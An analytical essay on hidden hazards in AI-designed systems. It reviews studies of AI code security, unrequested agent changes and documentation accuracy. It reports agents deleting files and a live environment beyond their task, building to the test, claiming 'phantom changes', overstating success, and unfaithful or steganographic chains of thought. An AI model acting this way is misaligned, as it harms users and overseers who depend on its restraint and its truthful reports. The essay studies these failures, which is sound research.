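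An agent can also record a reason for each choice and list the options it rejected. Deadlines matter much less when it can write a page of explanation in seconds, and it has no career that a frank note about a weakness could damage. However, the reason it gives may not be the one that led to the choice. Recording reasons also helps little with a layout search, which has only a score to record. The argument is strongest for code and drawings, where an agent chooses between options it can describe in words.

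AI also makes it easier to keep documents up to date. Suppose an engineer changes a timeout whose value also appears in the requirements, the test plan and the operators' manual. If she is busy, she might edit the code and leave the documents for later. An AI agent can update all of them within minutes.

However, an agent that rewrites the documents from the code alone will describe whatever the code does, including its mistakes. If someone types 80 seconds instead of 8, the old manual contradicts the code, and a careful reader may notice. Once an agent regenerates the manual from the faulty code, both contain 80, and comparing them no longer reveals the error. The agent therefore has to keep the original reasons for the design and check that the new code still satisfies them.

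A company can also run many copies of an AI over the same design. If each copy overlooks a given hazard with probability m, and the copies err independently, then all k copies overlook it with probability mᵏ. With m = 0.4, five copies together would miss only about 1% of hazards. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. If no copy can see a fraction b of the hazards, and m applies to the rest, the formula becomes:

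share missed = b + (1 − b) × mᵏ

With b = 0.1, one copy misses 46% of the hazards, five copies miss about 11%, and a thousand copies would still miss 10%. To reduce b, the company could use models from several makers, or tell each copy to look for something different, such as the effects of a power cut.

### One timeout, documented twice

Consider a controller that starts a pump for a flammable solvent. The liquid cools the pump's seal, so the seal heats up if the pump runs dry. To prevent this, the controller stops the pump if a sensor detects no flow within a set time. A human programmer might document the time like this:

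`FLOW_TIMEOUT = 8  # seconds. Was 5, kept tripping`

A reader learns that 5 seconds was inconvenient, but not what the timeout protects or how far anyone can safely raise it. A full record, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Stop the pump if the sensor detects no flow within 8 seconds of a start. |
| Reason | The empty pipe holds 12 litres and the pump moves 2 litres a second, so liquid needs 6 seconds to reach the sensor. The other 2 seconds are a margin. |
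| Rejected alternatives | 5 seconds: the pump stops before liquid can arrive. 14 seconds: only 1 second below the seal's limit. Temperature sensor on the seal: no room in the housing. |
| Assumption | The seal tolerates 15 seconds of dry running, then needs 10 minutes to cool (maker's data sheet). |
| Valid range | Above 6 and below 15 seconds, for a single start. |
| Dependent parts | Flow sensor, pipe, and the retry routine, which starts the pump once more after a failed start. |
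| Unsafe if | The retry begins before the seal has cooled. Two starts then add up to 16 seconds of dry running, and the seal may fail and leak solvent. |

The last row describes a hazard that a programmer could easily create without noticing. Suppose the retry routine has always tried again immediately. With a timeout of T seconds, n starts in a row keep the seal dry for n × T seconds. At the old setting this was 2 × 5 = 10 seconds, within the 15-second limit. At the new setting it is 2 × 8 = 16 seconds, which exceeds the limit. By raising the timeout to get rid of a nuisance, the programmer has created a hidden hazardous feature, even though every part of the controller still works as built.

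An agent that had to fill in the last two rows would have a reason to open the retry routine and add a ten-minute pause. The condition is also precise enough that a program could check it and reject any later change that allows n × T to reach 15 seconds without a cooling period.

### Who argues for this

The researchers who come closest to this position have mostly written about proofs, not records. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI systems to supply mathematical proofs that their code meets requirements set by people. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, and the paper mentions a checker of only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose the rule that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

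Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could demand such proofs even from "inscrutable AI systems". This answers part of the worry about opaque designs, since people could rely on a proven property without understanding how the design achieves it. But the proof would not reveal hazards outside that property, and they make no claim about design records. They acknowledged in 2023 that AI capable of verifying code at the scale they had in mind did not yet exist.

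In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues divide their approach to AI safety into three parts. A "world model" describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". The pump record does the same when it gives the seal's limit. For a driverless car, they also propose monitors that check during the drive whether the assumptions still hold and trigger a backup action if they don't.

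Dalrymple and colleagues also think that world models may be "interpretable by default" if a language model trained on human code writes them as programs. This claim applies only to the world model. For the systems an AI designs, they promise guarantees rather than explanations. They write in a footnote that people "need not understand the system or proof", only the short program that checks the proof.

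A comment on an online forum comes closer to the full argument. It responds to a story in which AI systems run more and more of the economy until people can no longer follow what they do. The commenter doubts that a single AI with a measurable job, such as designing a mining robot, would become unexplainable. Software is already enormously complex, but somebody understands each layer, and engineers could build auditing systems solely to find discrepancies. The commenter expects more mundane hazards. For example, an AI might remove metal that a car doesn't need to pass any crash test, and people might then die in crashes they would have survived in a more conservative design. Human designers make this mistake too, and an AI could have a corrected design ready for prototyping within a week.

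The commenter also expects people to keep receiving reports of how much performance a design gives for its cost, however strange the design looks. The story's author replied that this is the kind of understanding to be afraid of, because reports about outcomes are a bad way to learn about systemic risks. That is a good objection to performance reports, but a weaker one to a record like the pump's, which identifies a condition for failure before anything has failed.

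### True records, complete lists and readers

The argument holds only if the records are true. If the agent took the 15-second limit from the data sheet of a different seal, or made it up, the record would make a dangerous timeout look well founded. The scribbled comment would be safer because nobody would trust it. A proof likewise depends on its assumptions being true. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A design that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

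The lists of hazards and dependent parts also have to be complete. An agent could fill in every row about the pump correctly and still overlook the retry routine, and the hazard would be as well hidden as before. Horner and Atwood think any record of human reasons must be incomplete, because people can't consider every alternative. An AI can consider many more, but it needs a way to check that it hasn't missed one.

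The records also help only if someone uses them. The pump record needs more than 100 words for a single number, so a controller with 500 such numbers would need over 50,000 words of records, about the length of a short novel. Horner and Atwood warn that reducing designers' work often shifts it to reviewers. The A-7E document stayed useful because testers consulted it whenever they chose their tests. The pump record can prevent a leak only if the engineer who wants a faster retry, perhaps five years later, first looks up the timeout or has an agent do it.

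## Whether AI puts more hazards into what it designs

An AI could document its hazards well and still leave more of them hidden than a human team would, if it creates enough of them. In the formula for hidden hazards, the number created is N × p, where N is the number of features and p is the share of them that are hazardous. Most of the evidence on N and p comes from software, because researchers can ask an AI to write a function that a person has already written, then run the same checks on both versions.

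### The same function, written twice

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo did this in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), using 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C for about 34,000 public software projects. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Three AI models each wrote their own version of every function, given its opening line and the short description that came with it. Since the human and AI versions were meant to do the same job, a difference between them is unlikely to come from the choice of task.

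The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Human functions averaged 12.8 lines in Python, 14.1 in Java and 26.4 in C, compared with 6.6, 7.8 and 11.4 for the AI models. The AI code also branched less. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling, input checks and rare cases, but this is an interpretation, since they didn't test whether either version worked. If they are right, having fewer features makes the AI code worse, because the missing lines deal with unusual conditions.

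The researchers then ran static analysis, in which a program inspects code for suspect patterns without running it. Neither the human code nor the AI code had consistently fewer general defects. In Python, the checker flagged 55% of the human functions, 39% of those by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 62% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder. The types of defect differed more clearly. Human code tended to have tangled control flow, whereas AI code often had parameters that a function accepted but never used. In C, the human code had about 17,000 unused parameters, and each model's code had between 23,000 and 88,000.

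Most unused parameters do no harm, but one could easily be a hidden hazardous feature. If a function accepts a pressure limit and ignores it, a programmer who calls the function will think the limit applies.

For security, the researchers used a separate checker, Semgrep, and classified its findings with a public catalogue of known weaknesses. This table gives the share of functions with at least one finding:

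| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C. In Python and Java, the models' code had between 1.6 and 10.9 times as many high-severity findings as the human code. In C, the human code had more, with 13,565 high-severity findings compared with between 5,941 and 11,491 for each model. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, covered only Python and Java, and so made AI code look worse in general.

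Half of the findings in human C code were classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Every model produced fewer of these, but gpt-oss produced 1.7 times as many race conditions as people did, and DeepSeek-Coder 2.1 times as many. A race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first, is hard to catch because a test may run a thousand times without the events happening in the dangerous order. C code by these two models could therefore have fewer severe findings and still contain more hazards that testing misses.

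Despite AI's reputation for skipping checks, the AI-written Python also had fewer failures to check for unusual conditions than the human-written Python. This was the most common security finding in the human code, with 13,157 cases, compared with 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 1,539 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 528 for DeepSeek-Coder. Semgrep gives most of these findings its lowest severity rating.

### Per function or per line

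Because the AI functions were so much shorter, the comparison depends on the unit. Dividing the average number of security findings by the average length of a function gives a rough rate per line:

| Language | Human findings per 1,000 lines | AI findings per 1,000 lines | AI findings per function, relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 | 20 | 1.5 times |
| Java | 4 | 25 | 3.6 times |
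| C | 8 | 14 | 0.8 times |

In C, the AI code had about a fifth fewer findings per function but about 80% more per line. The rate per function is the better measure if the AI's shorter code does the whole job, since it corresponds to N × p for that job. But if the shorter code lacks input checks, somebody will eventually ask the AI to add them. The code will then grow, and the rate per line will better indicate how many weaknesses the finished program will have.

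Neither rate says anything about how much more software people will build because AI makes it cheap.

### What a pattern checker can't see

GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than three years old when Improta and colleagues published these results in September 2026. Each model also had only one attempt, of at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and could not see the surrounding project. A coding agent in 2026 reads the project first, runs the tests and fixes what fails.

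Static analysis has a more basic limitation, which would remain even with the newest models. A checker only finds patterns that somebody has written a rule for, and any developer can run the same checker before releasing the code, so the hazards it counts are among the easiest to find. The pump controller in the previous section became dangerous because a longer timeout interacted with a retry routine, and no line in either looks suspicious. A study of separate functions can't detect hazards like that, because the functions never run together.

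A finding also isn't proof of a hazard. A command that an attacker could exploit on a public website may be harmless in a script that one engineer runs on her own computer. Improta and colleagues point out that false alarms should affect human and AI code about equally, which is reasonable unless a rule happens to match the style of one or the other. Missing code distorts the comparison more. About 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions were empty or so malformed that the tools could not parse them. Semgrep can't find weaknesses in those functions, so the model's low rate in C is partly a result of its failure to write usable code.

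### A newer model on harder tasks

Improta and colleagues tested whether the problems persisted in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 of the functions, drawn from a set of 27,346 on which at least two of the older models had made the same type of mistake.

The difference in length largely disappeared. Claude's functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. General defects were almost equal too, with 933 in Claude's code and 947 in the human code. But the security checker flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones:

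| Language | Human, any security finding | Claude, any security finding | Human, high severity | Claude, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

The gap in Python was statistically significant, the one in C was borderline, and the one in Java could easily be chance. Claude's weaknesses were of familiar types. Its Python code had 26 findings of command injection, where an attacker can slip an instruction into a program's input, compared with 8 in the human code. Its C code had 18 race conditions, compared with 9 in the human code. Those numbers are small, but the older models had mostly shown the same tendency.

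These rates don't apply to ordinary programming. The researchers chose the tasks because AI models had done badly on them, and no one chose a matching set on which people had done badly. If newer models make some of the same mistakes as older ones, this choice makes the gap look larger than it would on typical tasks. Claude also wasn't told to write secure code and couldn't run a checker.

Still, this is the best available estimate for a recent model, and it can be put into the formula. Suppose AI designs contain a third more hazards in general, since 30.2% is about a third more than 22.7%. If testers and operators know of half the hazards in a human design, they would have to know of about 62% of those in the AI design to leave the same number hidden. Better records might well be enough for that modest increase. However, nobody has shown that hazards no checker can find follow the same ratio.

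### Code in real projects

Real projects have reviewers and users, so studying them could show what happens to AI code after it is accepted. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined changes to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly reported vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities in code the study attributed to AI were about as severe as those in human code, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. However, 86.8% of the vulnerabilities in AI code could be exploited over a network, compared with 80.8% of those in human code.

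Projects rarely record who or what wrote each line, so Wang and colleagues had to guess with a detector. They tested it on equal numbers of human and AI files. It recognised 72.2% of the AI files (its recall), and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI really were (its precision). The share of human files it mislabelled follows from these:

false positives = recall × (1 / precision − 1) = 0.722 × (1 / 0.716 − 1) ≈ 29%

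If the detector performs as it did in the test, it would attribute about 29% of files to AI even in a project written entirely by people. In the real projects, it attributed 45% of TypeScript files to AI and 25% of Java files, which is lower than the rate expected for purely human code.

With this many errors, the AI group must contain a lot of human code and the human group some AI code. This mixing makes AI and human code look more alike than they are, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that AI and human vulnerabilities are equally severe. The difference in network exposure may be real, but it could arise because developers use AI more for web software. Wang and colleagues also give conflicting answers on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes. We can learn little about p from their study, but it shows why the question is hard to settle from public code.

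### Building on an agent's code

A hidden hazard often does no harm until someone changes the code around it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this by having agents build on both human-written and agent-written code. They took 1,377 tasks from real projects and removed the relevant function bodies. An agent rewrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for the existing behaviour and had not already solved the next task. An agent then attempted that next task twice, once from the original human code and once from the agent's replacement.

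The experiment tested four models on four collections of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent code. Most of the drops were between 3 and 8 percentage points, and the largest was 13.1, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for the model GLM 4.7 on long tasks from professional projects. In the other four combinations, agents did as well or better with agent code. The biggest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but that comparison had only 16 tasks, so the gain amounts to one task.

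In 454 cases, the starting code affected whether the agent succeeded, and in 64.3% of those it succeeded only with the human version. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of the starting code's complexity did not predict which version would lead to success. The clearest predictor in that code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

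For example, the human code might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code substitutes an empty value and continues. In a pump controller, this could mean that the pump keeps running without a reading when a sensor stops responding, instead of shutting down. Both versions pass the existing tests if no test simulates a sensor failure. This is closer to a hidden hazardous feature than anything a pattern checker finds, because the agent's code works as built and testing did not reveal the change.

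Patel and colleagues did not establish that these changes are usually harmful. They used another AI to label the changes, and it traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the agents, because the tests for the second task came from the human project and may require details of the human version, such as a particular type of error. An agent that made a different but equally safe choice could fail them. Agents did all the work, so the results don't show how human engineers would have fared with the agents' code.

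The researchers found that when an agent had changed how the code handled inputs or errors, the next agent left the change untouched in 85.9% of the cases examined. A hazard introduced this way can therefore remain in a project while other code comes to depend on it.

### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can also do things its task didn't require. If the task succeeds, the person who assigned it has little reason to look for them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures these extra actions using about 7,400 small tasks built from 115 real projects. The researchers asked agents to complete a function, move one to another file, delete a file or run a test, then compared what the agents did with what the tasks required.

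These are some of their results for tasks in which the agent had to write a function. Smolagents and OpenHands are open-source agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5 here. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent and used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Unwanted result | smolagents | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the function's description | 50.5% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Created a file nobody requested | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
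| Changed an unrelated file | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Made unnecessary changes to the environment | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Did not achieve the task | 9.5% | 18.0% | 1.0% |

The figures of more than 50% are less alarming than they look, because on these tasks the researchers counted changes to the function's written description, since the code was supposed to be new. Rewording a description doesn't change what a program does, though it can remove the only statement of what somebody wanted the function to do.

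Changes to the environment are more worrying. The environment is everything the program runs on, such as installed packages and system settings. Suppose an agent installs a package to get its function working and does not list it anywhere. The function passes its tests on that computer, but may fail on another, or behave differently when someone updates the package. A reviewer who reads only the changed code would see nothing unusual. Claude Code failed 1.0% of its tasks but made unnecessary changes to the environment in 9.8%, so in at least 8.8% it completed the task and also made an unnecessary change. An AI judge decided which changes were unnecessary, and many may have been harmless.

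Agents also deleted files without being asked, in 24% of file-management tasks for smolagents with GPT-5 and 16.5% for OpenHands with the same model. A deletion is easier to notice than a changed setting, and someone can restore the file if the project has a version history.

These results can't show whether agents do this more than people, because they mainly compare agents with each other. Human programmers also tidy up neighbouring code and install packages without telling anyone. The differences between agents suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the tools around a model. When Do and colleagues gave the agents guidelines and tools designed to prevent these problems, unwanted behaviour fell by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands. A company could therefore reduce this source of hazards without waiting for a better model.

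### Meeting the test instead of the requirement

Tests cover only part of what people want from a design, and an agent may put its effort into that part. This is known as building to the test, and it makes the agent's work depend on what people check. The layout search that keeps any shape with a better score is similar, but an agent has usually also received the full requirement in words.

Suppose the pump controller must never let the pump restart until its seal has cooled for ten minutes, and the only test starts the pump, blocks the flow, and checks that a second start has to wait. An agent could write a timer that passes this test but resets when someone switches the controller off and on again. The pump could then restart at once with a hot seal. Because the controller passed its test, the operators would have good reason to believe that the protection works.

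The agent might even have thought of the problem. In specification satisficing, an agent considers an option that would meet the requirement, then settles for one that doesn't. ("Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good-enough option instead of seeking the best.) Here, the agent might consider saving the time of the last start in permanent memory, choose ordinary memory because it's simpler, and move on when the test passes.

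A human programmer in a hurry could make the same choice. But an agent's work log may show the better option, so someone could find the hazard by searching the log for options the agent considered and dropped. That would increase f, the share of hazards found, but only if the log is accurate and the agent doesn't simply state in its final report that the requirement is met.

More tests would help in both cases, but a tester would have to think of switching off the power. Patel and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their agents restored everything the existing tests covered, and the differences that mattered later were often in error handling, which tests tend to cover less well. This doesn't show that the agents were aiming at the tests, since they may just have guessed at behaviour nobody had specified.

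### The outages at Amazon

If AI were already putting many serious hazards into designs, some of them should have caused accidents. Several outages at Amazon in 2025 and 2026 led people to suspect this had happened, but they were different sorts of event.

In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, disrupted websites and apps around the world. Amazon blamed a latent race condition in the software that manages network addresses for one of its databases. Two copies of a program were applying address plans. One copy was unusually slow and replaced a new plan with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as outdated, which left the database's main address empty. The race condition is a clear example of a hidden hazardous feature, since each copy followed its design. But Amazon did not attribute the design to AI in its account of the failure, and people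 have been creating race conditions for as long as they have written parallel programs.

AI was more directly involved in an incident that December. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes to a live system, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was unavailable for 13 hours in part of China. Amazon disputed the account, saying the cause was user error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

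Even on the newspaper's version, the December incident was a destructive action by an agent, not a hazard that an agent had left in a design. Do and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups within seconds. Such accidents are a reason to limit what agents may do, whereas a hazard in a finished design remains after the agent has gone. If Amazon is right, the December incident did involve a hidden hazardous feature, but people had created it by setting an overly broad permission.

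In March 2026, after problems with Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. Outsiders can't check its answer because only Amazon has access to the full records.

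No public evidence firmly links any of these outages to a hazard that an AI left in a design, but that is only weak evidence that such hazards are rare. To establish the link, an investigator would need to know which lines an AI wrote, whether a person edited them, and whether the dangerous choice was the AI's or came from its instructions. Few companies publish that much about a failure. Surveys in which managers blame incidents on AI code don't establish the link either, because a manager may know that a faulty program contained AI code but not whether that code caused the fault. As AI writes more code, more faulty programs will contain some of it, even if it is no worse than human code.

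### From software to physical design

The software results apply most directly to machines that contain software. Much of the code that controls pumps, brakes and medical devices is written in C, where AI models avoided many memory errors but often produced more race conditions. Controllers respond to sensors, timers and operators at once, so the order of events matters a great deal. An engineer who uses AI to write this code would have good reason to spend more of her review checking for timing errors than she would with a colleague's code.

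The results for Java and Python code are of very little use for estimating p for physical shapes. A language model can repeat insecure patterns from the code it learned from, whereas a layout search has no such patterns to repeat, and its p depends on what the score covers.

N is also harder to compare, because counting parts would understate the complexity of the AI-designed amplifier in which one structure does four jobs.

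One finding about code probably carries over to physical designs. Agents' code could pass every existing test and still handle bad inputs differently from human code. Likewise, a physical design can meet its specification and still behave differently from a conventional design under conditions the specification doesn't cover. Human engineers often add margins that no specification requires, or choose a standard part because it has survived decades of use. A search removes such a margin whenever that improves the score. To measure the effect, researchers could give human engineers and an AI the same specification for a part, build both designs, and test them under conditions it doesn't cover.

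## Whether AI-written records match what was built

An AI that puts more hazards into its designs could compensate by recording more of them. Records raise f, the share of hazards that somebody finds or records, only if agents actually write them and they accurately describe the design. It is less clear whether a record must also give the agent's real reason for each choice.

### Code that changes without its documentation

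Documentation drift occurs when someone changes code without updating its documentation. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) examined 29,669 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. The paper counted a pull request as drifted if it changed at least one code file but no documentation file, such as a manual or a README. By this rule, 63.2% had drifted, with rates ranging from 48.1% for Claude Code to 72.8% for Devin. Agents updated documentation most often when they added features and least often when they fixed bugs or restructured code.

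The rule can flag drift where there is none and miss real drift. It flags an agent that explains a timeout in a comment beside the code, because comments aren't documentation files. It also flags restructuring that needs no new documentation because the program's behaviour stays the same. But it misses an agent that rewrites a pump controller and only corrects a spelling mistake in the changelog.

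The result also depends on whether one counts pull requests or changed files. Among accepted pull requests, those with documentation changed 16.3 code files on average, and those without changed 4.2. These averages and the total number of files imply that roughly 70% of changes to code files came in pull requests that also changed at least one document. However, a single edited README is unlikely to describe changes to 16 files.

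De Michele and Tantithamthavorn also checked how often somebody later fixed a bug in the same files. At first sight, documentation seemed to make things worse:

| Accepted pull requests | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Later fixes per pull request, within 30 days | 3.78 | 2.11 |
| Code files changed per pull request | 16.34 | 4.17 |
| Chance that a changed code file gets a later fix, within 30 days | 14.1% | 15.3% |
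| The same, within 90 days | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| Chance that a later change to the file comes with documentation, within 90 days | 48.2% | 24.0% |

The first row is misleading because a pull request that changes four times as many files is more likely to have at least one of them fixed later. When the researchers compared single files, the result reversed. Files changed without documentation were 8.6% more likely to get a fix within 30 days, and 11.7% more likely within 90.

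That difference is only 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points in absolute terms, and missing documentation may not be the cause, because the comparison doesn't control for the type of task. Agents seldom document bug fixes, and a file that has just needed one fix is probably more likely than average to need another. Counting later fixes also misses any faults that nobody noticed.

The last row of the table suggests that gaps in documentation tend to persist. Part of the difference arises because developers on some projects care more about documentation. Within the same project, documenting a file still raised the chance of later documentation by 18.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 34.8). The later documentation may also cover a different part of the code.

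All these pull requests date from December 2024 to August 2025, so the agents are at least a year older than those in use now. OpenAI's Codex opened 65.8% of them, and Claude Code only 1.4%. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, counted the same collection separately and got nearly the same result, with documentation in 37.0% of the pull requests that changed code. They warn that one project supplied 8,911 of the pull requests, which makes the true rate across projects much less certain than the size of the collection suggests.

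### Whether people do any better

De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable figure for people, because the collection lacks file details for human pull requests. The 63.2% therefore can't show that agents document less than human programmers do.

The indirect evidence slightly favours the agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Code's accepted pull requests with others that the same developers had made in the same projects without it. Documentation was a purpose of 22.1% of Claude Code's pull requests and 14.0% of the developers' own. But developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and they may hand over the documentation they don't want to write. Gao and Chen consider the agents' overall rate high, but they compare it with published rates at which people update code comments, which are a different kind of documentation.

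Gao and Chen also examined 557 recorded sessions between developers and agents. Instruction files for agents and the agents' own working notes made up 63.7% of the documentation that agents wrote or edited. These notes could contain the plans and rejected options that a design record needs, but an operator is unlikely to look for them there.

The order of work also matters, because documentation written after the code can easily end up describing whatever the agent built, including its mistakes. When an agent changed code and documentation in separate steps, it changed the code first in 82.5% of cases. Gao and Chen saw no session in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation, although their method would miss a comparison made in the model's reasoning.

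### Phantom changes and missing ones

Even when an agent leaves the manual alone, it describes its work in the pull request. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, tested 23,247 of these descriptions, from the collection that De Michele and Tantithamthavorn used. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

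The scope term measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The file-type term measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file it mentioned, such as tests. The last term measures whether the wording fits the type of task. The 406 descriptions (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 were counted as highly inconsistent. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and at most 0.9% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

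The score misses many bad descriptions. In a sample of 600 that Gong and colleagues judged by hand, it caught 54.8% of the misaligned ones, and 74.2% of those it flagged really were misaligned. If it performed equally well on the whole set, the true number would be:

406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550, or 2.4%

This correction is rough because the researchers chose the sample by agent, task and score rather than purely at random. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate.

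The researchers classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by their main problem. In 45.4%, the agent claimed a change it had not made (a "phantom change"). In another 22.0%, the agent understated the scope of its work, and 18.8% contained only placeholder text.

The first two errors can both hide a hazard. Suppose an agent describes a change to the pump controller as "Adds a ten-minute cooling pause before a retry", but the code contains no pause. Anyone who relies on the description will think the pump has a safeguard that it lacks, and may decide not to fit a temperature sensor. Or suppose the agent writes "Raises the flow timeout to 8 seconds", but has also made the retry routine try twice. The description is true but omits the second retry, which is now a hidden feature. Gong and colleagues' score would probably miss this case, because a short description suits a small change.

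Many of the phantom changes probably never endangered anyone. Projects accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's highly inconsistent pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that many of these pull requests were plans for work the agent never finished. Among accepted pull requests from all five agents, 115 of about 18,400 (0.6%) were highly inconsistent.

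### Agents' descriptions compared with people's

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) directly compares how well AI agents and people describe their code changes. Pham and Ghaleb sampled about 600 pull requests from each group, out of 33,596 by agents and 6,618 by people. A pull request may contain several commits, which are saved steps with a short message each. To judge a message, they had a language model write its own from the changed code, then measured how similar the two were in meaning. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents' messages and 0.68 for people's. When GPT-4o rated the messages out of ten, the median was 4 for agents and 2 for people.

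People did slightly better than agents at summarizing the whole pull request, with a median of 0.88 compared with 0.86. Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single steps well but are worse at combining them into a summary of the whole change. This could make hazards that arise from interactions harder to notice, since a reader is more likely to spot a conflict between a timeout and a retry routine if one summary mentions both.

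A description can score high on similarity and still be wrong. "Waits ten minutes" and "waits one minute", for example, would probably get nearly the same score. The measure for summaries also compares the description with the commit messages rather than the code, so a hazard missing from both does not lower the score. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that GPT-4o may rate text higher because an AI wrote it.

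The researchers found that later commits removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had added, compared with 4.10% of those that people had added. The removed ones had lasted a median of 3 days when agents added them and 34 days when people did. The researchers think this is partly because agents did more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly. Even so, faster turnover makes any record harder to keep accurate, because documentation of a removed function is wrong until somebody updates it.

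Labels on agents' pull requests are less reliable than labels on people's. Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026), in *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, found that 29.0% of agents' pull requests labelled as documentation changed no documentation file, compared with 16.6% of people's. Some of these pull requests may have edited explanations inside code files, which the researchers did not count. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), another comparison based on the same collection, was more favourable and found agents "generally coherent in how they describe their edits".

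### Reports of what the agent did

Agents also report on their work to the developer who assigned it, and errors are much more common in these reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports against the recorded sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them.

This doesn't contradict the 1.7%. Gong and colleagues used a formula to find descriptions that didn't fit the code as a whole. Yang and colleagues checked the claims in each report by hand and flagged a report if it contained even one bad claim. They also counted claims that went beyond the evidence, such as "the fix works" when the agent's checks hadn't shown that. Some of those claims may have been true.

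Of a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and said this ensured they would exist. The code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with a comment, so the code discarded them all. The user discovered this only because the same errors came back.

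A database error shows up at the next startup. If the agent had made the same mistake when adding a cooling pause, nobody would notice until a pump restarted with a hot seal, and the agent's report would make testing the pause seem unnecessary.

### The reason on record and the real reason

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the result. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which it can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, but write words that don't reflect what it is computing. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which is called steganography.

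The most obvious risk is that a design record contains a false reason for a choice. Suppose an agent copies a timeout of 8 seconds from an example in its instructions, then writes that liquid needs 6 seconds to reach the sensor and that it added a 2-second margin. A reader would think the agent had calculated the timeout from the size of the pipe.

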